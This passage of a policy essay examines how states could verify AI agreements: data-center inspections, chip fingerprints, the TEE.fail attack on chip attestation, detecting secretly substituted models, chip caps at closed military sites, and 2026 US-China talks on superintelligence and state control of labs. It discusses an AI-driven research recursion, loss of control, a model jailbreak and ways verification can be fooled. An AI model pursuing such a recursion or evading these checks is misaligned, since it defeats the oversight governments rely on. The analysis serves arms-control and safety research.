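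Large training runs have more in common with nuclear technology. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a data center can train a better chatbot or an AI that begins a recursion. States let inspectors into civilian nuclear plants partly because inspectors learn little there about their armed forces. When West Germany discussed such inspections with the United States in 1967, it worried about industrial espionage but, in Vaynman and Volpe's account, didn't mention wider military risks. It also saw that inspections could show Moscow that it had no secret bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

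A remote campus used only to train models could benefit in the same way. Its owner would still fear for its commercial secrets, probably more than West Germany did, because a stolen algorithm can be worth billions of dollars. Once an army rents a hall there, inspectors threaten military secrets as well, and the campus moves toward the dead zone. Governments choose where to put their work, so they could also reverse this.

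### What an inspector would have to establish

An inspector would have to check several things about a site to rule out a bid for superintelligence. The operators of a classified site would probably allow some of these checks and refuse others.

| Fact to establish | Evidence needed | Likely answer from a classified site |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips it has, and of what type | Delivery records and a physical count | Acceptable if inspectors don't learn who uses them |
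| How much power it uses | A meter on the supply line | Monthly totals perhaps, hourly readings no |
| Whether it is training a model or running one | Traffic between chips, or records from the chips | Probably refused |
| The purpose of a run | Code, data, prompts and results | Refused |

Even power meter readings could reveal secrets, because consumption might rise in the days before an offensive if a command used AI to plan its air strikes. Delaying the readings by a few months would protect the operation, but a recursion might last only a few months, so rivals might not see the readings until it was over.

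Traffic between chips used to be a fairly good sign of training. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips exchange updates in step, whereas a model that answers customers runs on smaller groups of chips and is busier during the day. This difference is shrinking because in reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model spends much of its time producing answers to be scored. A recursion would also run finished models a great deal, because they would be the AI researchers developing the next one.

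Purpose is therefore the most important fact to establish and the one a classified site would guard most closely. Even reading the code an AI writes might not reveal its purpose, because a lab could describe much of the software for training models as support for breaking into networks.

### How far the technical methods have come

Work by Koopmanschap and Barten suggests that satellites can already find most large data centers. Coe and Vaynman hope that better sensing will let states check more agreements from outside, as it did for American and Soviet missile silos. But sensing reveals much less about what a facility is used for. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote of nuclear facilities in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection", and the same is true of data centers.

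In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, while their owner keeps a log of the whole run. Inspectors would then sample some chips and repeat small parts of the run to check that the log and the fingerprints agree. The fingerprints don't reveal the model, and an unexplained fingerprint would show that the chip had done undeclared work.

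Nvidia's recent chips can already issue a signed statement of their identity and the software they are running. But in October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys and could forge statements on which Nvidia's protected mode relies. Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect customers from a prying cloud company, and a government that owns the data center and has years to study the chips is a much tougher opponent.

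Researchers have also made progress on checking what a finished model is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) repeats some of a provider's work on a trusted computer, using the same random numbers, and compares the outputs. When a provider secretly substituted a heavily compressed version of the model, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Inspectors could use something similar to confirm that a hall was running only an approved model. But the trusted computer needs the model and the prompts, and armed forces wouldn't hand over the prompts.

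For this situation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would report only a verdict. They prefer an AI because a human inspector can't avoid learning secrets and might leak them. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

Nuclear disarmament researchers have built a simpler device of this kind. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier" for checking warheads, in which a detector measures radiation inside a closed box and shows inspectors only a green or red light. It worked in trials, but no treaty has used it to verify warheads. The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust it, because the host fears that the box will leak secrets and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light.

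An AI inspector would have the same problem and a much less definite question to answer. Plutonium has a known radiation signature, but deciding whether a research program amounts to a bid for superintelligence takes judgment. The AI would have to be capable enough to understand a frontier project and hard enough to fool that both governments would accept its verdict. No one seems to have tried this at a working data center.

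Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and partly because nobody could verify compliance. The inspections they propose face the same difficulties, although the threat of sabotage gives states a stronger reason to cooperate.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. They thought a combination could eventually work, but many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group that includes American, Chinese and British researchers, is also cautious. It discusses methods based on oversight,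 proofs and infrastructure, and reports that they vary in maturity. At present, then, a state could probably count most of a cooperative rival's chips, but it couldn't verify what a classified site was using them for.

### What states have accepted near military secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the openness they want to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory, including military bases, at short notice. The treaty limited the cameras so that observers could tell a tank from a truck but see little finer detail, and the host could inspect the aircraft beforehand. States accepted this because observers could see only the outside of buildings and equipment, so the analogy fits finding data centers much better than assessing what happens inside them.

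Agreements that allowed inspections indoors gave inspectors much less freedom. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman describe how the 1987 treaty solved this problem with a sensor at the one production plant that American inspectors monitored. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape.

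Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that imperfect monitoring can be good enough and that Iran would probably have refused a deal that opened its bases, because inspectors might have collected targets for a future war.

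States could also have a neutral agency carry out inspections and report only whether each side is complying. A host country might not trust the agency, since the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. With AI, trust could be even harder to establish, because many of the people able to understand a frontier training run work for American or Chinese labs.

These arrangements have not lasted well. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Open Skies and intermediate-range missile treaties among those that states have abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023. New START expired in February 2026.

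### Closed sites with a cap on computing

The closest precedent for a classified AI site is an exemption in the standard nuclear inspection agreement. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much material it has withdrawn, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details of the use.

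For AI, each side could declare a few closed sites, with a cap on the number of chips they hold. Inspectors would stay outside, where they would count the chips entering and leaving and read a power meter at the fence. Any chips beyond the cap would have to be in sites that inspectors could enter. The armed forces would keep their secrets, and a lab that moved forbidden work into a closed site would have too few chips to get far.

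The cap would have to shrink over time as algorithms improve. Suppose a frontier training run needs 200,000 chips for three months, and each side may keep 20,000 chips in closed sites. The same run would take 30 months there, long enough for rivals to feel fairly safe. But Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, the closed sites could repeat the run in under four months. Normally the frontier would have advanced by then, but if an agreement stopped it from advancing, a secret project could catch up and overtake it. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about MAIM as a whole. They think rivals can probably see each other's projects fairly well today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this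 could change.

Armed forces would resist a shrinking cap just as they were finding more uses for AI. A cap low enough to prevent training may still be high enough to allow a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If we guess that each copy needs two chips, the 20,000 chips in the closed sites could run all of them, although the copies would need more chips for their experiments.

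The larger weakness is the chips outside the declared sites. Using public data, Epoch AI can't trace about 4.5 million frontier chips to an owner, enough for more than 20 runs of the size in the example. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, and most of those chips are surely used for ordinary work. But a limit of 20,000 chips in closed sites means little until states can account for most of the chips elsewhere.

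Even so, a cap is probably the most practical of these proposals, because a defense ministry would have to provide only numbers. It would work best if states also kept military work away from large training runs.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest another way out of the dead zone, by regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. This suits drones, as in the earlier example of two navies that agree on when their drones may return fire. It doesn't suit superintelligence, because a state can respond to bad behavior only after the damage is done, and the forbidden behavior, automated research, happens inside a building where outsiders can't see it.

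### American and Chinese steps in 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, but the two countries had little to build on from earlier talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting on military AI in Geneva as a mismatch, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. That channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

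Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders' September summit that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the proposed alert channel was for incidents that threaten national security. At the summit, the two governments agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue but described them differently. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House also said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The differing terms add to the confusion over which projects MAIM would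 forbid.

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements didn't explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

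Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

These are steps toward notification, in which a government chooses what to report, rather than verification, which would let the other side check. The alert channel would be least dependable for an accident on a classified network, because a warning might reveal what the military had been using the AI to do. Neither government has announced an inspection of the other's data centers or a joint trial of any verification method. They could begin by testing chip counts and power meters at a commercial site, much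 as Britain and Norway practiced verification on mock warheads.

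## Whether military demand leads to a state-run superintelligence project

A cap on the chips in closed sites works only if frontier research takes place elsewhere, in company buildings that inspectors could enter. If a government took over a leading lab, it could move the research into a closed site. A government might take over a lab because its armed forces rely on frontier models, and its weapons program would then have become the project that MAIM forbids.

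### From a contract to state control

A government can have several kinds of power over an AI lab, listed here roughly from least to most:

1. **Large customer.** The government buys a product, and if it dislikes the terms it can only take its business elsewhere.
2. **Priority claims on computing.** The government, or a company working for it, goes to the front of the queue for chips or data center space.
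3. **Compelled access.** The government uses a model on terms that the company has refused.
4. **Security control.** Officials decide who may work on a model, who may use it and how the lab guards its weights.
5. **Ownership or direction.** Officials decide what the lab builds next.

Governments can skip stages, and a lab can pursue superintelligence without any of them.

In 2025 the American government was mostly a customer of AI companies. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order that November, went a little further. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. Twenty-four organizations agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The stated aim is faster scientific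 discovery, so the mission is closer to a partnership than to a state superintelligence project. But a foreign analyst would notice that some of those laboratories also design nuclear weapons.

The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AI was also milder than its name suggests. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) included two specific measures in the recommendation. Congress would authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, and the few programs with that rating have included the Trident nuclear missile. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters noted that the commission gave no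 specific investment strategy.

The commission's goal was much more ambitious than its methods. It wanted the United States to race to build AI that would surpass the smartest people at every task, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence. A journalist who covers the AI race criticized the commission in the Obsolete Newsletter for making this its top recommendation on "threadbare evidence".

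### The Defense Production Act

DX ratings get their legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry during the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties have stretched the definition of national defense to turn the law into a general tool of economic intervention. The Biden administration used the act to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the order behind that requirement a year later.

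The Defense Production Act is a weak basis for nationalization. It once allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

When Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act against Anthropic, Lawfare argued that the legality depended entirely on what he was demanding. An order for a model the company already sells would resemble the act's normal use, but an order to retrain the model without its safety limits would require a product that didn't exist. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. By the end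 of that week, the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It chose instead to stop being a customer, and Lawfare was analyzing the blacklisting.

### Security control and ownership in 2026

The government has intervened more forcefully over security. In June 2026, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within days of their release, which led the company to shut off access to both (Masnick 2026). The government was responding to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to officials. The interruption was temporary, since Anthropic announced newer versions of both models in November.

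In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it, with the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, among its other leaders. Days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. The task force soon told companies to report and fix any rogue behavior by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force may not become a strong central authority. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that it has to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet.

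In June, Trump also said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A 5% stake would not normally let officials choose a lab's research, and Trump presented the idea as a way to share AI's profits with the public. The proposal is better evidence of government interest in AI companies than of military pressure.

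In China, the state directs labs without owning them. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities before releasing them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. That August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the attempt failed. These reports show considerable security control and some interference in DeepSeek's choice of chips, but they don't show officials ordering a lab to build superintelligence.

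### The argument for a pathway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it absurd to expect the American government to let a startup develop superintelligence by itself, and he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily rather than be seized, and to work with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. The core researchers would move to a secure site. His main reason for expecting a government project was that companies can't protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese spies.

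That same year, Convergence Analysis, a research group, used the term "soft nationalization" for government control that grows through many partial measures while the companies stay private. The events of 2026 fit this pattern better than they fit a single state-run project, although the dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet passed.

Both forecasts start from the importance of AI to national security in general. A version that starts from military demand needs four premises:

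1. Armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
2. The government then finds private control of those models intolerable.
3. It takes over a lab, and secrecy and public money follow.
4. The lab it controls pursues superintelligence, and not just better military tools.

There is fairly good evidence that the US military depends on commercial AI models. The American Security Project, a research group, mentions reports that the military used Claude in its January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The military very likely used Claude again in the war with Iran. Intelligence agencies and military hackers have the strongest reason to want the newest models.

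The military can depend on frontier models without depending on one company. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials found its control intolerable, but they could switch to other suppliers within months, so they had little need to take over the lab. Switching would have been much harder if Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else.

On the third premise, secrecy has followed military work, but public money mostly hasn't. The Manhattan Project needed government money because nobody else would pay for an atomic bomb, whereas investors and ordinary customers already pay for frontier AI.

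Advocates of the pathway tend to take for granted the last premise, that a government that took over an AI lab would use it to pursue superintelligence. The American government took over the country's railroads in December 1917 because the war effort depended on them, and returned them just over two years later. Its aim was to make the existing service reliable rather than to develop new kinds of trains. A government might similarly take over a lab to guarantee supply, and might even slow the lab's most speculative research.

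The argument depends heavily on whether one lab pulls far ahead. If several labs stay close together, rough guesses for the premises might be 90%, 20%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes a state superintelligence project about 5% likely. If one lab had a long lead, the last three might rise to 70%, 80% and 80%, making the project about 40% likely. An intelligence recursion could create such a lead, so a takeover is most likely when rivals would already be most afraid of the lab.

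### Defense money and lab revenue

Militaries want tools that behave predictably, and many of the tools they buy are narrow, like the guidance software in a small drone. A more intelligent model that sometimes refuses or misreads orders may be less useful to a commander than a simpler one that reliably follows them. The Pentagon also wants several suppliers, which gives officials less reason to control any one lab.

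Armed forces are also small customers. The Pentagon's 2025 awards were worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November 2026 article "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...". The full award equals about 1.2% of that, but $200 million was a ceiling and covered up to two years. If the Pentagon had spent it all evenly over two years, it would have provided about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the latest rate.

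The military's share has also shrunk quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, when the award was new, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same $200 million would have been about 14% of it. The growth since then came from commercial rather than military demand.

Military AI budgets are larger than these contracts, but most of that money goes to other things. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mainly uncrewed aircraft. That is less than Anthropic earned in a single quarter. Even if the figure grew several times, most of it would probably go to drones. China publishes no comparable number. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the People's Liberation Army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is probably far too low now.

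Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be more than $120 billion in today's economy. By comparison, the four awards of July 2025 total at most $800 million.

A government can have much more influence over a company than its spending suggests, though, because it can also give orders. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales would cost it as much as the whole Pentagon award in about 26 hours. The June export controls covered only two models, but they worked without the government buying anything. Officials also influence which chips a company can export, how fast it can connect a data center to the grid, and whether defense contractors may do business with it.

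The revenue figures are good evidence that the Pentagon can't steer a frontier lab by threatening to cancel a contract, but they are little help in judging whether Washington could take one over. A rival that watched only government budgets could miss a state project completely, because private investors might already have paid for the chips.

### How a rival would read each stage

| Relationship | What a rival could infer | Whether MAIM would count it as a bid for dominance |
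|---|---|---|
| Large customer | Very little | No |
| Priority claims on computing | Depends on who gets the chips | Yes, if they supply a declared race to superintelligence |
| Compelled access | The government badly wants an existing model and doesn't control the lab | No |
| Security control | The lab is guarding against thieves, or a secret project is beginning | Unclear |
| Ownership or direction | The government would get any breakthrough first | Only if the research aims at superintelligence |

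Priority claims can either delay or speed up a frontier lab's training runs. If an army takes 50,000 chips from a cloud company to analyze satellite images, the lab may have to postpone its next run, which should reassure rivals. If the government gives the lab's own orders priority, the run comes sooner. An outsider who saw only a DX rating for "AI" couldn't tell which was happening.

Security control is probably the hardest stage to interpret. A lab will check its employees and restrict access to its buildings whether it is protecting its weights from terrorists, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, or has begun a secret bid for superintelligence. A security clearance system would also shut out many of the best researchers, since their paper notes that a large fraction of those on an American project would have to be Chinese nationals. Beijing would then lose possible sources inside the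 lab just when it most wanted to know what the lab was doing.

In principle, ownership shouldn't matter to the deterrence regime, because Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter any recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, whoever runs it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway. A private lab would cross the line if it handed its research to AI, while a state lab could plan fuel deliveries without crossing it.

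Hendrycks and colleagues don't quite apply this standard to the commission's 2024 plan. They describe it as a bid for monopoly that would use the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, which satellites would easily see and rivals could attack. They expect extreme escalation as the typical result. But the commission's recommendation mentions no compound. It calls for contracts and priority ratings, and its stated goal is the alarming part. If three American authors can read a state-run project into that plan, Chinese officials presumably would too. Under MAIM, rivals would therefore probably treat a project as a bid for dominance once it received priority ratings, if the government had announced that it was racing to superintelligence. Without an announcement, they might not react until the lab closed itself to outsiders.

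A takeover would also change a rival's sabotage calculation, but two effects would partly offset each other. A rival would lose more from a breakthrough that went straight to a government, so L, the loss averted by stopping it, would rise, as it does for a lab that builds weapons. But attacking a government installation would invite heavier retaliation than attacking a company, so C would rise too. If L rose from 100 to 150 and C doubled from 10 to 20, the threshold in the peacetime example for a commercial site would fall only from 43% to about 42%.

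The takeover would have more effect on q, rivals' suspicion that a bid exists. If officials suddenly took control of a lab they had left alone for years, rivals would want to know what those officials had seen.

### Whether state control would make restraint easier

Some people want more state control for reasons that have little to do with winning a race. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), describes the companies as embedding themselves in the security state. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that people make the same argument for central control in every technological revolution.

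State control might help deterrence too. At least a dozen American labs now compete, and a president who promised China that the United States would stop a recursion would have to restrain all of them. The president could order a single state project to stop, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree to limit their missiles partly because each government owned its missiles and could scrap them.

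Barnett and Scher partly support this in their analysis of a US National Project, in which Washington races to develop advanced AI and then controls it worldwide. They list two advantages: the government could impose safeguards centrally, and dangerous models would spread less. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a National Project and high if the government continues its light-touch approach. But they rate the risk of war as high under the project and medium under the light-touch approach. They reject both courses, and rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in each.

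Their scenario assumes a race, so it doesn't settle what a state project meant for restraint would do. Such a project might not stay restrained, because officials who had spent tens of billions of dollars on it would have careers to protect, and generals who used its models would object to a pause.

State ownership can also make cheating easier. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons program, much of it inside a state agency that claimed to do civilian work. A private lab's work is harder to hide because it sells its models to the public, so foreign governments can test them, its investors expect to hear about its progress, and its employees can quit and join a competitor. A state project could cut off all of these sources of information, and a rival would then have to rely on spies or on inspections that armed forces would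 resist.

A government also doesn't need to own a lab to stop it. In June, officials used an export rule to take two frontier models off the market. If Congress gave it the power, the government could presumably also license large training runs or forbid labs from handing their research over to AI. That would offer most of the benefits of state ownership for restraint while leaving the labs visible to outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together halt a project. These would work on private data centers as well as public ones.

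It would be harder to convince a rival that such controls were meant to limit the labs. The Super Intelligence Force orders companies to report rogue AI, as a safety regulator might, but Trump also gave it the job of keeping the United States ahead and put his intelligence chief in charge.
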